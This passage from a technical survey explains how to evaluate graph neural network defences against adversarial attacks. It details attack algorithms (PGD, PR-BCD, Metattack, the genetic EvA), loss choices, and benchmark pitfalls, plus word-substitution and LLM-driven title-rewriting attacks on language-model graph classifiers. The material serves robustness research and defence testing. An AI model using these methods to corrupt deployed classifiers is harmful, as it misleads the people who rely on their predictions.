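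Certificates can cover this type of attack as well, as in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024).

### Changing the text

In a text-attributed graph, each node comes with raw text, such as a paper's title and abstract. A language model can turn the text into features for a GNN, or make the prediction itself with information about the graph in its input. Either way, the attacker can change words, and the usual budget for feature changes is unsuitable. A single changed word may alter every number in the feature vector, and many changes to the vector correspond to no readable text. The need for readable text also limits node injection. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which injected nodes with real text became less effective as the text became easier to read.

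*TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems in which a language model makes the prediction. Its text attacks replace words with others of similar meaning, using only the predicted class from the model's output. The table shows the accuracy (%) of two of the systems before the attack and under the more damaging of two attacks.

| Data set | GraphPrompter, clean | GraphPrompter, attacked | LLaGA, clean | LLaGA, attacked |
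|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 67.7 | 41.5 | 87.8 | 46.7 |
| PubMed | 94.4 | 72.2 | 89.0 | 62.8 |
| OGB-Products | 80.0 | 56.2 | 73.1 | 45.7 |
| OGB-Arxiv | 72.7 | 49.9 | 73.2 | 53.2 |

LLaGA lost almost half its correct predictions on Cora. The third system, GraphTranslator, lost a smaller share, but it classified only 24.5% of Cora's nodes correctly before the attack. Shuffling the list of possible classes in the prompt also lowered accuracy substantially, although it left the graph and the nodes' text unchanged.

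Ma and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They combined eight text encoders with three GNNs to make 24 victim models, and poisoned the training data with six edge attacks and three text attacks, one each on characters, words and sentences. Under both kinds of attack, the models with language-model features were more accurate than a baseline with simple word features and lost a smaller share of their accuracy. The gap was widest at high perturbation rates. One of the four data sets appeared after many of the language models, so those models are unlikely to have seen its answers in training. Ma and colleagues found no systematic link between prior exposure to a data set's answers and robustness.

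The two studies are compatible because Zhang and colleagues compare each system with its own clean accuracy, while Ma and colleagues compare it with a weaker baseline under the same attack. A model can lose a lot of accuracy and still do better than simple word features. The attackers also differ. The text attack in *TrustGLM* repeatedly queries the victim model to find a wording that fools it, while Ma and colleagues' attacker does not know the victim model and has to prepare the poisoned text in advance.

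A model's robustness to edge changes can differ considerably from its robustness to text changes, but these numbers don't show by how much. Chen and colleagues cite findings that edge attacks are less effective against models built on language models, and the table above shows how badly such models can do when the attacker rewrites the text. However, Zhang and colleagues computed their edge attacks on a surrogate such as a GCN to avoid repeated queries, whereas their text attacks worked on the victim directly. A larger loss of accuracy under the text attacks may therefore be due to those attackers' better access. There is also no natural way to equate a number of changed words with a number of changed edges. A fair comparison would at least give both attackers the same access and report accuracy over a range of budgets for each.

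Chen and colleagues set separate limits for edges and text, so they don't have to decide how much text change equals one edge change. Their attack, BadGraph, first retrieves nodes whose content is very different from the target's. A language model then selects one of these to link to the target and one existing neighbour to disconnect. It extracts a keyword from the newly linked node and works it into the target's title, so that the text and the edges mislead in the same direction. The attack reduced performance by up to 76.3%.

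That figure needs some caution, because the language model's task is to write a title for a new paper that fits the other node's category. If it succeeds, the new title may describe a paper on the other topic, and a changed prediction may be correct. Unlike with false citations, people can check this by reading the titles. An evaluator should have them label a sample of the rewritten texts before counting changed predictions as errors.

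### Matching the test to the claim

Published tests do not always use the type of attack a defence was designed to resist. GCORN, for example, comes from a 2024 paper on bounding the robustness of GNNs to feature attacks, but the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues tests it with edge attacks. Averaged over seven attacks with one change each, GCORN misclassified 22.3% of the target nodes on Cora in the evasion setting, compared with 26.7% for an undefended GCN. This is a fair measure of how GCORN handles edge changes, but it doesn't show whether GCORN resists feature attacks, and the benchmark's feature tests left it out.

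The main test should use the perturbations an attacker could make in practice. A defence meant to protect a review site from fake accounts should be tested against node injection, with both optimised features and features copied from real users. A defence for crowd-sourced labels should be tested against adversarially chosen label flips as well as random ones. A paper that claims robustness to "structural attacks" in general needs separate results for edge insertion, edge deletion and node injection.

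Some defences may need a further test because of how they work. Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard use features to identify suspicious edges, so an attacker who can edit features can disguise a harmful edge, which an edge-only test would miss. A defence that has learned to rely mainly on a node's own features should be tested against a feature attack and compared with an MLP under the same attack.

Some attackers can make several types of change at once. Ma and colleagues found that combining edge and text poisoning was more effective than using either alone. A test that combines types should state a separate budget for each and also report results for each type alone, so that readers can see which type caused the damage.

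## Choosing and tuning general-purpose attacks

An evaluator who has fixed the budget and the type of perturbation still needs an algorithm to find a harmful one. Every such algorithm relies on approximations, so a defence may survive only because the algorithm missed a perturbation that would have broken it. Most papers use one of a handful of general-purpose attacks, which work on almost any GNN without a redesign. Switching between these attacks can lower the same model's accuracy by a further ten points or more, and so can changing only the loss that the attack maximises.

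| Attack | Usual aim | How it picks edges |
|---|---|---|
| FGA | One node or the whole test set | Computes one gradient and flips the top-ranked edges together |
| Nettack | One node | Flips the best edge according to a simplified GCN, then repeats |
| Greedy brute force | One node | Tries every nearby edge on the victim model, keeps the best, then repeats |
| PGD | One node or the whole test set | Adjusts fractional edge changes over many steps, then samples whole ones |
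| PR-BCD | The same, on large graphs | Runs PGD on a changing random subset of edges |
| Metattack | The whole test set, by poisoning | Computes a gradient through training, flips the best edge, then repeats |
| EvA | One node or the whole test set | Recombines and mutates lists of edges, keeping the most harmful |

### One gradient for all changes

The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) treats the entries of the adjacency matrix as continuous and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry on the clean graph. Missing edges with large positive gradients are candidates for addition, and existing edges with large negative gradients are candidates for deletion. FGA ranks all the candidates and flips the top $\Delta$ at once. Because FGA needs only one gradient calculation, Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend it for quick prototyping, followed by a stronger attack.

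The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but an attacker must add or remove whole edges. In the earlier averaging model, a node and its two neighbours score +1. If an inserted link to a −1 neighbour has weight $w$, the average is $(3-w)/(3+w)$, which has a slope of −2/3 at $w=0$. By that slope, two insertions should lower the average to −0.33 and flip the node, but they only lower it to +0.2, and the attacker needs four. FGA can also make more changes to a node than it needs. If the five steepest gradients all belong to one fragile node, FGA makes five changes there when one might have been enough.

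Recomputing the gradient after every flip reduces both problems. One run of this greedy attack at the largest budget also covers all smaller budgets, since its first ten changes are its attack for a budget of ten. However, it cannot undo an early change that turns out to be poor.

### Greedy search for a single node

Nettack makes one change at a time but uses no gradients. It removes the non-linear function between the two layers of a GCN, so that the class scores become

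$$Z = \hat L^2 X W$$

where $\hat L$ is the GCN's averaging matrix and $W$ a single matrix of weights. For a target $v$ with true class $y$, Nettack works out how each candidate change to the edges would alter

$$\max_{c \neq y} Z_{vc} - Z_{vy}$$

and makes the change that gives the highest value. It repeats this until it has used up the budget. The weights can come from a separately trained surrogate or from the defence under attack.

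The simplification makes each candidate quick to evaluate, but the best edge for a linear model may not be the best for the victim. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared PR-BCD, which attacks the victim directly, with SGA, which also computes its changes on a linearised GCN. Against a GCN on Cora ML, with a budget of half the target's degree, PR-BCD flipped the predictions for 65% of targets and SGA for 51%. On the much larger ogbn-arxiv graph, with a budget of a quarter of the degree, the rates were 92% and 58%. The surrogate explains only part of the difference, because PR-BCD also flipped more predictions on Cora ML when the victim was itself a linear model (57% to 43%). The rest is probably because SGA searches only a small part of the graph around the target.

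Mujkanovic and colleagues use an attack they call greedy brute force, which needs neither a surrogate model nor gradients. It separately flips each possible edge that touches the target or one of its neighbours, runs the victim model on each resulting graph, and keeps the most harmful flip. It repeats this on the altered graph until the target is misclassified or the budget runs out. For a target with three neighbours in their version of Cora ML, each step takes nearly 10,000 runs of the model. That is practical for one node at a time on a small graph, and the attack works on any model, including one whose gradients are useless. This was their most effective local attack, and PGD and Nettack rarely beat it.

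Even so, surviving the greedy search is little evidence that a defence can withstand more than one change. Two flips may be harmful only in combination, and the search will miss them if neither looks good alone. Even for a single change, the search is not quite exhaustive, because it leaves out some edges that an attacker can use to alter the degrees of nodes two steps away, and a GCN's weights depend on those degrees.

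### PGD and its version for large graphs

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can revise its choices. It gives every possible edge change a value $p$ between 0 and 1, which it treats as the probability of making that change. Each step moves these values along the gradient and then brings them back within the budget:

$$p^{(t)} = \Pi_{[0,1]}\left(p^{(t-1)} + \alpha\,\nabla \ell_{\text{attack}} - \eta\right)$$

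Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{[0,1]}$ sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the values add up to more than $\Delta$, the algorithm subtracts the same amount $\eta$ from each to bring the sum down to $\Delta$. Suppose the budget is one change and three candidates have values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 after the gradient step. Subtracting 0.3 from each leaves 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to one. A candidate's value therefore shrinks over repeated subtractions unless its gradient updates make up for them.

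After the last step, the values are still fractions, so PGD uses them as probabilities to sample whole edge changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues draw 100 perturbations within the budget and keep the one with the highest loss. PGD's weakness is that the fractional graph it optimised can fool a model even when none of the sampled graphs does.

PGD also needs a gradient for every pair of nodes. On PubMed, with 19,717 nodes, this takes about 20 GB of memory, and on ogbn-arxiv the full adjacency matrix alone would take up 115 GB. PR-BCD, which Geisler and colleagues designed for such graphs, holds only a random block of candidate edges in memory. After each step it replaces the candidates whose values have fallen to zero with new ones. Later it stops drawing new candidates and fine-tunes those it has.

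On a small graph, this saving does not weaken the attack. With 10% of the edges on Cora ML, PR-BCD left a GCN with 64.5% accuracy and PGD left it with 66.2%. The size of the block matters more on a large graph. There are about 14 billion pairs of nodes in ogbn-arxiv, so a block of three million holds roughly one pair in 4,800, and even 500 blocks with no overlap would cover only about a tenth of the pairs. Geisler and colleagues argue that an effective attack does not have to test every edge, and their results support this. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of an MLP. But if a defence withstands the attack on such a graph, it has been tested against only a small sample of the possible edge changes.

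### Metattack: gradients through training

For poisoning, the attacker needs to know how an edge change will affect the trained weights. Metattack gets this by treating the whole of training as one long formula. If training starts from weights $\theta_0$ and takes $E$ steps of size $\beta$, the final weights are

$$\theta_E(\tilde A) = \theta_0 - \beta \sum_{k=0}^{E-1} \nabla_{\theta_k}\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_k}(\tilde A, X),\, y\big)$$

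Every term depends on the graph $\tilde A$, so Metattack can differentiate the trained model's attack loss with respect to $\tilde A$ through all $E$ training steps. The resulting gradient is called a meta-gradient. Metattack flips the edge with the most promising meta-gradient, retrains the model on the new graph, and repeats.

Generating an evasion attack and training the victim on the resulting graph takes less computation than using meta-gradients. However, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks with meta-gradients almost always do more damage, especially their own Meta-PGD, which combines meta-gradients with PGD's fractional edges. A poisoning test that only reuses evasion perturbations is therefore likely to make the defence look stronger than it is. An attack's strength also depends on how it simulates training. When Mujkanovic and colleagues used Adam, a popular optimiser, for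 Metattack's simulated training, the attack was sometimes weaker than with plain gradient descent.

### Where the loss sends the budget

Accuracy has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until a prediction flips. Gradient attacks therefore maximise a smoother quantity, and many global attacks have used cross-entropy, which is also used for training. Cross-entropy equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. A higher value does not always mean a better attack. With three classes and probabilities of 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of the others, the prediction is correct and the loss is 0.92. With 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for one other, the prediction is wrong and the loss is only 0.80.

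In a global attack there is a worse problem, because all nodes share one budget. Let $m$ be a node's margin, meaning the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class. The node is misclassified if $m$ is negative. With two classes, three common losses are

$$\text{cross-entropy: } \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \text{Carlini–Wagner: } \min(-m,\,0), \qquad \text{tanh margin: } -\tanh(m)$$

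where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Consider three nodes and an attacker who can make one change, which lowers the margin of one node by 1. The last three columns show how much each loss rises if the attacker spends the change on that node.

| Node | Margin before | Margin after | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, already misclassified | −3 | −4 | **0.97** | 0 | 0.00 |
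| B, barely correct | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.92** |
| C, confidently correct | 3 | 2 | 0.08 | **1.00** | 0.03 |

Only a change to B causes a new error, and the attacker chooses B only with the tanh margin. With cross-entropy, the attacker chooses A, which was already misclassified. A larger budget would not help, because each further change to A raises the loss by almost 1, so the attacker keeps changing A and never reaches B. With the Carlini–Wagner loss, the attacker skips A but chooses C, which would take four changes to flip.

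Geisler and colleagues observed the same pattern in real attacks. With a one-layer GCN on PubMed and a budget of 1% of the edges, attacks that maximised cross-entropy used much of the budget on nodes that were already misclassified. In some runs, accuracy fell and then recovered almost to its clean level while cross-entropy rose throughout, so judging the attack by its loss alone would have been misleading.

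They also proved when a loss leads to the best result, assuming that the attacked nodes do not influence one another and that a node with a larger margin always takes more changes to flip. The attacker then flips the most nodes by starting with those that need the fewest changes. A loss produces this order if it ignores misclassified nodes and rises most steeply just above the decision boundary. Masked cross-entropy, which averages cross-entropy over only the correctly classified nodes, meets both conditions when there are two classes.

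The table shows the accuracy (%) of an undefended GCN on Cora ML after each attack changed 10% of the edges. Without an attack, the accuracy was 82.7%.

| Loss | Greedy gradient attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1 | 73.6 |
| Tanh margin | 65.3 | 66.2 |

Masking roughly doubled the damage from the greedy attack, from 9.1 points to 18.6. It did not help PGD, although PGD's search method does not appear in the proof. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy stops rewarding the edges responsible, but PGD still subtracts $\eta$ from their values at every step. Their values shrink until the node is classified correctly again, and the cycle repeats. The tanh margin loss keeps rising slightly past the decision boundary, so PGD pushes the node far enough beyond it to stay misclassified.

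The tanh margin is the best default loss for PGD and PR-BCD, and masked cross-entropy is the best default for greedy global attacks. At very large budgets, however, Geisler and colleagues found that a loss that gives more weight to confident nodes could do better, perhaps because these nodes are the hardest to flip and the attacker has to start on them early.

Their results for transfer attacks contain a more important exception. They computed PGD perturbations on an undefended GCN, the surrogate, and applied them to Soft-Median-GDC, a defence that replaces averaging with a softened median. With 10% of the edges perturbed, the defence kept 75.8% accuracy under the tanh margin loss and 74.5% under cross-entropy. With 25% perturbed, it kept 71.6% and 68.4%. The tanh margin therefore did less damage than cross-entropy to the defence, although it had done more to the surrogate. One possible explanation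 is that the tanh margin stops pushing nodes soon after they cross the surrogate's decision boundary, and a more robust model needs a stronger push. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who tunes a transfer attack on the surrogate alone can end up with a weaker test.

For a single target there is no other node to waste the budget on, and Mujkanovic and colleagues simply use the margin.

### EvA: a search without gradients

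EvA, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues released in July 2025, uses neither gradients nor a fractional graph. In their tests on CoraML, they easily found edges where the gradient favoured a flip that weakened the attack. They also found pairs of flips that were harmless separately but harmful together, and pairs that were harmful separately but harmless together. A method that ranks edges one by one cannot detect these interactions.

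EvA is a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by selection and random variation. Each candidate is a list of edges to flip, with as many entries as the budget allows. A global attack proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random lists in which every edge has at least one end among the attacked nodes.
2. Apply each list to the graph, run the victim model and record its accuracy. Lower accuracy makes a better candidate.
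3. Choose parents by repeatedly drawing two lists at random and taking the better one.
4. Cut two parents at random points and join the pieces. From (12, 40, 77) and (5, 31, 91), where each number stands for a pair of nodes, a cut after the second entry gives (12, 40, 91).
5. Replace each entry with probability 1% by a new random edge, one end of which must be an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly.
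6. Keep the best lists and return to step 2, for 500 rounds.

This takes about half a million evaluations of the model, though EvA can combine many altered graphs into one large graph and evaluate them together. An outside attacker could rarely send that many queries, but an evaluator who owns the model only needs enough computing time.

A 2018 study by Dai and colleagues had already included a genetic attack as a baseline, but researchers had largely forgotten it because gradient attacks did better. Akhondzadeh and colleagues started from a version of that baseline and added their improvements separately. The table gives a GCN's accuracy (%) on CoraML, which was 81.1% before the attack.

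| Version | 5% of edges | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, random mutation | 78.9 | 76.9 | 75.1 |
| Cross-entropy, targeted mutation | 72.5 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Accuracy, random mutation | 54.0 | 48.3 | 44.4 |
| Accuracy, targeted mutation (EvA) | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the loss. The genetic search was nearly harmless with cross-entropy but became one of the strongest attacks available with accuracy. The loss does not explain EvA's whole lead over PR-BCD, however, because PR-BCD already used the tanh margin, which worked almost as well as accuracy inside EvA. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck in solutions that no small change improves. They also found that EvA spent more of its budget on well-connected nodes and nodes with large margins. The rule of attacking the easiest nodes first leaves these nodes until last, and it assumes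 that attacked nodes do not affect one another. On a small graph they do, so attacking a harder node may be worthwhile if it helps to flip several nodes.

### How far the scores fall

In experiments by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack, and they report the same average in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The next table compares EvA with PR-BCD on CoraML in the inductive setting, at a budget of 5% of the edges that touch the attacked nodes.

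| Model | Training | PR-BCD | EvA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Normal | 58.6 | 41.0 | 17.6 |
| GCN | Normal | 66.5 | 53.0 | 13.5 |
| GCN | Against LR-BCD | 69.8 | 56.3 | 13.5 |
| GCN | Against EvA | 71.3 | 57.9 | 13.3 |
| GPRGNN | Normal | 64.8 | 51.5 | 13.3 |
| GPRGNN | Against LR-BCD | 72.9 | 63.4 | 9.5 |
| GPRGNN | Against PR-BCD | 71.5 | 62.9 | 8.7 |
| GPRGNN | Against EvA | 70.3 | 60.9 | 9.5 |

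Adversarial training still helps under EvA, the stronger attack. For GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD, the gain in accuracy over normal training is about 8 points under PR-BCD and 12 under EvA. The results vary by several points between splits, so this is not firm evidence that the gain is larger than people thought. EvA does, however, lower the accuracy that a user can count on.

Soft-Median-GDC also held up comparatively well. EvA did significantly more damage to it than PR-BCD did, but needed a budget of at least 20% to push its accuracy below that of an MLP. For many other models, including some that were adversarially trained, about 5% was enough. Since a user could always ignore the edges and use an MLP instead, the budget at which a model falls below an MLP is a reasonable measure of how much tampering it can withstand before it stops being useful.

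GAT did much worse. At a budget of 10%, PR-BCD reduced its accuracy to 49.6%, while EvA reduced it to 15.3%. PR-BCD therefore underestimated the possible damage to GAT by at least 34 points in this set-up, compared with at least six in the earlier tests with local limits.

These results mean that earlier scores were too high as estimates of worst-case robustness. PR-BCD's figures were correct measurements and valid upper bounds, but EvA found graphs within the same budget on which the same models made many more mistakes. No standard correction would fix the older figures, because the difference in the table ranges from 9 to 18 points. The choice of attack can even change which of two models scores higher. Among those trained against EvA, the GCN is one point ahead of GPRGNN under PR-BCD and three points behind under EvA. Both gaps are within the variation between splits, so this example is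 weak evidence of a real change in order, but many published rankings depend on gaps of that size.

EvA's scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy too. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used an off-the-shelf genetic algorithm, which became stronger with a larger population or more rounds. EvA is also not always the strongest attack. In the transductive setting, with a budget of 20% of the edges, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy to 56.1% and EvA reduced it to 57.4%.

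For attacks on a single node, Akhondzadeh and colleagues replaced accuracy with the tanh margin, because accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1. All unsuccessful lists would therefore score the same, leaving the search with no guidance. In the single-target test on CoraML described earlier, 16 nodes resisted PR-BCD and two resisted EvA. PR-BCD was ahead only with a budget of one, where there are no combinations to find.

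### Signs of a weak attack

An evaluator cannot check directly how close an attack came to the worst case, but some results do show that it fell short.

The quickest check is to compare the attack with random changes. DICE, which randomly adds edges between classes and deletes edges within them, takes almost no computing time. If an optimised attack does no more damage than DICE at the same budget, either the search has failed or the model hardly responds to edges. To tell these apart, the evaluator can delete all the edges. If the predictions change, the model does use the edges, and the search has probably failed.

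Accuracy should also fall as the budget grows. An attacker can always leave part of the budget unused, so a larger budget can never make the best attack less damaging. If accuracy rises instead, the search must have missed better attacks, and if it stays flat well above the MLP's accuracy, the result is suspicious. On ogbn-arxiv, the basic version of EvA reduced a GCN's accuracy from 70.5% to 66.9% at a budget of 1%, but only to 63.5% at 10%. The graph was too big for the search. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues divided the attacked nodes into groups and attacked one group after another, accuracy fell to 61.1% and 47.6% respectively. The same change made PR-BCD considerably stronger.

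Mujkanovic and colleagues carry the best perturbation from each smaller budget over to the larger ones, so their curves cannot rise. This gives the tightest bound and is the right way to report a result. But it also hides any rise that would reveal a problem with an attack, so the evaluator should look at the raw curve for each attack first.

The evaluator should keep increasing the number of steps, the block or population size, and the number of random starting points until the model's accuracy stops falling, and publish the final values. A plateau shows only that this particular attack has stopped improving, and a different attack may still do more damage. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues increased PR-BCD's block from 500 candidates to four million and gave it more steps, it barely improved, although EvA found much more harmful graphs. Judged by its plateau alone, PR-BCD would have looked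 like a strong attack that had reached the limit of possible damage.

For attacks that use fractional edges, Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the difference between the loss before and after sampling. A large drop means that the attack found a harmful fractional graph but lost most of the effect when it rounded the edges. If a gradient attack does worse than greedy brute force or EvA on the same model, this suggests that its gradients are unstable or uninformative, as they were in the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. Fixing the gradients usually means changing the attack to suit the defence.

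No single attack is reliable enough to use alone. For a global evasion test on a small graph, a reasonable minimum is PR-BCD with the tanh margin and EvA, plus a second PR-BCD run with cross-entropy if the attack is a transfer. For a single node, the evaluator should add greedy brute force. For poisoning, the evaluator should run Metattack and also retrain the model on the best evasion perturbations. All of these attacks should target the defended model directly where possible, and the score at each budget should come from the most damaging attack.

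## Selecting target nodes, victim models and datasets

A strong attack can give a misleading result if the evaluator tests it on unusual nodes, a poorly tuned model or a graph that happens to suit the defence. Ngo and colleagues examined these choices in their 2026 benchmark of local attacks, which took about 453,000 training runs. Changing the targets or the tuning sometimes shifted the misclassification rate by more than 15 percentage points, and one of the best attacks became one of the worst on a different kind of graph.

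### How the benchmark works

The Graph Robustness Benchmark of 2021 deals mainly with global evasion attacks. Ngo and colleagues wanted to cover local attacks, poisoning and heterophilic graphs, in which linked nodes mostly belong to different classes. They used three homophilic citation graphs, in which linked nodes mostly share a class (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed); two heterophilic graphs of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel); and the larger citation graph ogbn-arxiv.

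They ran seven attacks: FGA, Nettack, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, GOttack and a naive baseline of their own, L1D-RND. GOttack resembles Nettack but saves time by considering only edges to nodes with certain positions in the graph's small-scale structure. The victims were four undefended models (GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA) and several defended ones. The paper's abstract mentions eight defences, but its tables contain nine. Six have already appeared in this report: GNNGuard, Jaccard-GCN, RGCN, GRAND, RUNG and GCORN. The other three are GARNET, which rebuilds the graph from its broad pattern of links, ElasticGNN, which tolerates large differences across a few edges, and NoisyGNN, which adds random noise to the model.

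For each model and graph, the procedure is as follows:

1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and choose the hyperparameters that give the best accuracy on the clean validation nodes.
2. Train the model and pick 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly.
3. Attack each of these nodes separately with one to five edge changes, and check whether the model now gets it wrong (evasion).
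4. Retrain the model on the perturbed graph and check again (poisoning). Restore the clean graph before moving to the next node.
5. Do this for three training runs on each of five splits.

Each reported rate therefore summarises 750 attacks. The exception is ogbn-arxiv, which has a single split.

The pseudocode for this procedure appears to reverse the success indicator. It scores a target as 1 if the model still classifies it correctly, then takes the average score as the success rate. By that definition, L1D-RND with one change would have a success rate of 86.8% against a GCN on Cora, but the table gives 13.2%. The text defines success as a flipped prediction, and the tables evidently use that definition. The total number of runs is also slightly too high, because the count for tuning adds the 14,151 hyperparameter configurations to the 340,350 runs that tested them. Neither error affects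 the reported rates.

### Which nodes to attack

Most studies of local attacks select 40 targets as the Nettack paper does: the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest, and 20 random ones. The FGA and SGA papers instead choose all their targets at random. Ngo and colleagues keep the two groups chosen by margin, reduce the random group to ten, and add the ten correctly classified nodes with the most neighbours and the ten with the fewest.

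The mix of target nodes affects the score even if the attack and the model stay the same. Suppose an attack flips 10% of high-margin nodes, 90% of low-margin nodes, 50% of random nodes, none of the best-connected nodes and 70% of the least-connected ones. It would flip 20 of Nettack's 40 targets (50%) and 22 of the new benchmark's 50 targets (44%).

In tests on undefended models, including degree as a criterion lowered the rates by 9.8 points on average, with drops of about 7 points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15 on PubMed. For PR-BCD with two changes against a GCN on PubMed, the rate fell from 62.8% to 36.5%. The order of the attacks changed much less, and no attack's average rank moved by more than 1.7 places.

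High-degree nodes account for most of this. In the poisoning tests on homophilic graphs, their misclassification rates were only 0.05 to 0.28, even though the models had no defence. In the evasion tests on Cora, the three strongest attacks flipped 88% of nodes with one neighbour, 61% of those with five, 31% of those with ten and 18% of those with fifteen. The decline is uneven (the figure for twelve neighbours is 47%), but the standard deviations at these higher degrees are often 30 percentage points or more.

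Ngo and colleagues conclude that well-connected nodes are inherently more robust and that earlier tests overstated both the power of attacks and the fragility of GNNs. The first conclusion depends on their attack budget, which allows the same one to five changes per target regardless of its degree. When Mujkanovic and colleagues made the budget proportional to degree, the success rate no longer depended on degree. High-degree nodes are therefore safer when an attacker can change a fixed number of edges, but not necessarily when the attacker can change a fixed share of a node's edges.

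The second conclusion is only partly right, because the new mix is not representative either. The ten best-connected nodes make up a fifth of the targets but less than 0.4% of Cora. Only the random group is suitable for estimating the risk to a typical node, and it has just ten nodes per run.

Choosing each model's targets from its own correct predictions also makes defences hard to compare, because they are tested on different nodes, and the nodes an inaccurate model misclassifies without an attack are left out of its test. It would be fairer to draw one random sample of test nodes, attack the same nodes on every model, and count those a model misclassified beforehand as errors. Results for nodes of very high and very low degree are still useful, but they belong in separate columns.

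### Which models to attack, and how well to tune them

The published attacks in this benchmark compute their perturbations on a surrogate model, which is a GCN for every attack except SGA. An attack can therefore look strong only because the victim resembles the surrogate. PR-BCD beat Nettack in 10 of 15 settings when the victim was a GCN on a homophilic graph, but on GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA it no longer beat even FGA in evasion. Across all four undefended models, Nettack was the best attack in 36 of the 48 evasion settings with two to five changes.

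GraphSAGE was the most robust of the four. Averaged over the homophilic graphs and all budgets, Nettack's poisoning rate was 48.0% on GraphSAGE and between 53.4% and 57.4% on the others. This fits the recommendation in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) to process a node's own representation separately from its neighbours', as GraphSAGE does. In a GCN, each false neighbour also reduces the weight of the node's own features, and a separate channel avoids that. Zhu and colleagues found that models with this design and no explicit defence were more robust than the best undefended model without it, both under attack and in certified robustness. Adding the design to explicit defences improved performance under attack by up to 18.33% over the best defended model without it.

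Tuning a victim model's hyperparameters can raise or lower the measured attack success rate. On Cora, PGD with four changes flipped 59.6% of targets on a tuned GCN and 44.3% on one with fixed hyperparameters. On PubMed, Nettack with four changes flipped 42.9% on a tuned GraphSAGE and 58.7% on a fixed one. Across all the comparisons, tuning changed the rate by 5.2 percentage points on average, with changes ranging from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 19. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer but sometimes more robust on PubMed.

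Tuning the victim may not explain all of this, because Ngo and colleagues also tune the surrogates, which would make the attacks stronger if it improved them. Their comparison seems to switch off both kinds of tuning together. L1D-RND helps separate the two effects because it has no surrogate. Its success rate on GIN and GraphSAGE fell by 9.2 points on average when the victims were tuned, so tuning did make those models more resistant to crude changes. SGA usually became more effective with tuning on Cora and Citeseer, whichever model it attacked, which suggests that its surrogate had improved.

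Tuning should be standard, since nobody would deliberately deploy a badly configured model. The tuning effort should also be similar for every defence, but in this benchmark it ranged from 6 configurations for Jaccard-GCN to 48 for GNNGuard and 4,374 for GRAND. The benchmark also doesn't vary the method for drawing a model's initial weights, although Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that it affects robustness. Varying it would have required hundreds of thousands of further runs.

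### Nine defences and a nearly random attack

The table gives the percentage of targets that each model misclassified after one edge change in the evasion setting, averaged over the seven attacks. A dash means that the run exceeded the 120-hour limit or, for Jaccard-GCN, that the code failed.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
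| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | – | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20.8 | 19.6 | 28.5 | – | – |
| GCORN | 22.3 | 19.5 | – | 18.1 | 15.3 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 | 21.3 | 22.2 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
| NoisyGNN | 23.7 | 27.0 | 16.1 | 57.4 | 45.9 |
| RGCN | 26.8 | 22.0 | 31.4 | 26.3 | 25.0 |

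GNNGuard is clearly ahead on the homophilic graphs, while RGCN is no better than an undefended GCN on Cora and PubMed. NoisyGNN's result on PubMed looks too good. FGA and PGD have success rates of zero there at every budget, in both evasion and poisoning, although Nettack reaches 60.5% with five changes. Both attacks work elsewhere, so a technical fault is the more likely explanation. Without FGA and PGD, NoisyGNN's average on PubMed is 22.5%.

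Poisoning did more damage than evasion to all nine defences on Cora. The paper's tables contradict its main text, which describes poisoning as generally easier to defend against. For undefended models on homophilic graphs, Nettack's rate with one change rose from 27.8% in evasion to 32.5% in poisoning. This is an increase of 4.72 percentage points, or about 17%, although the paper calls it a relative increase of 4.72%.

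Averages over attacks can hide a serious weakness, such as the one L1D-RND exposed. For each change, this attack chooses with equal probability between the two moves described under perturbation types: linking the target to a hub (a well-connected node), or cutting the target's edge to the neighbour whose surroundings have the largest feature values. It needs no labels, gradients or surrogate model. With one change, it attacks 50 targets on Cora in about 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 seconds for PR-BCD.

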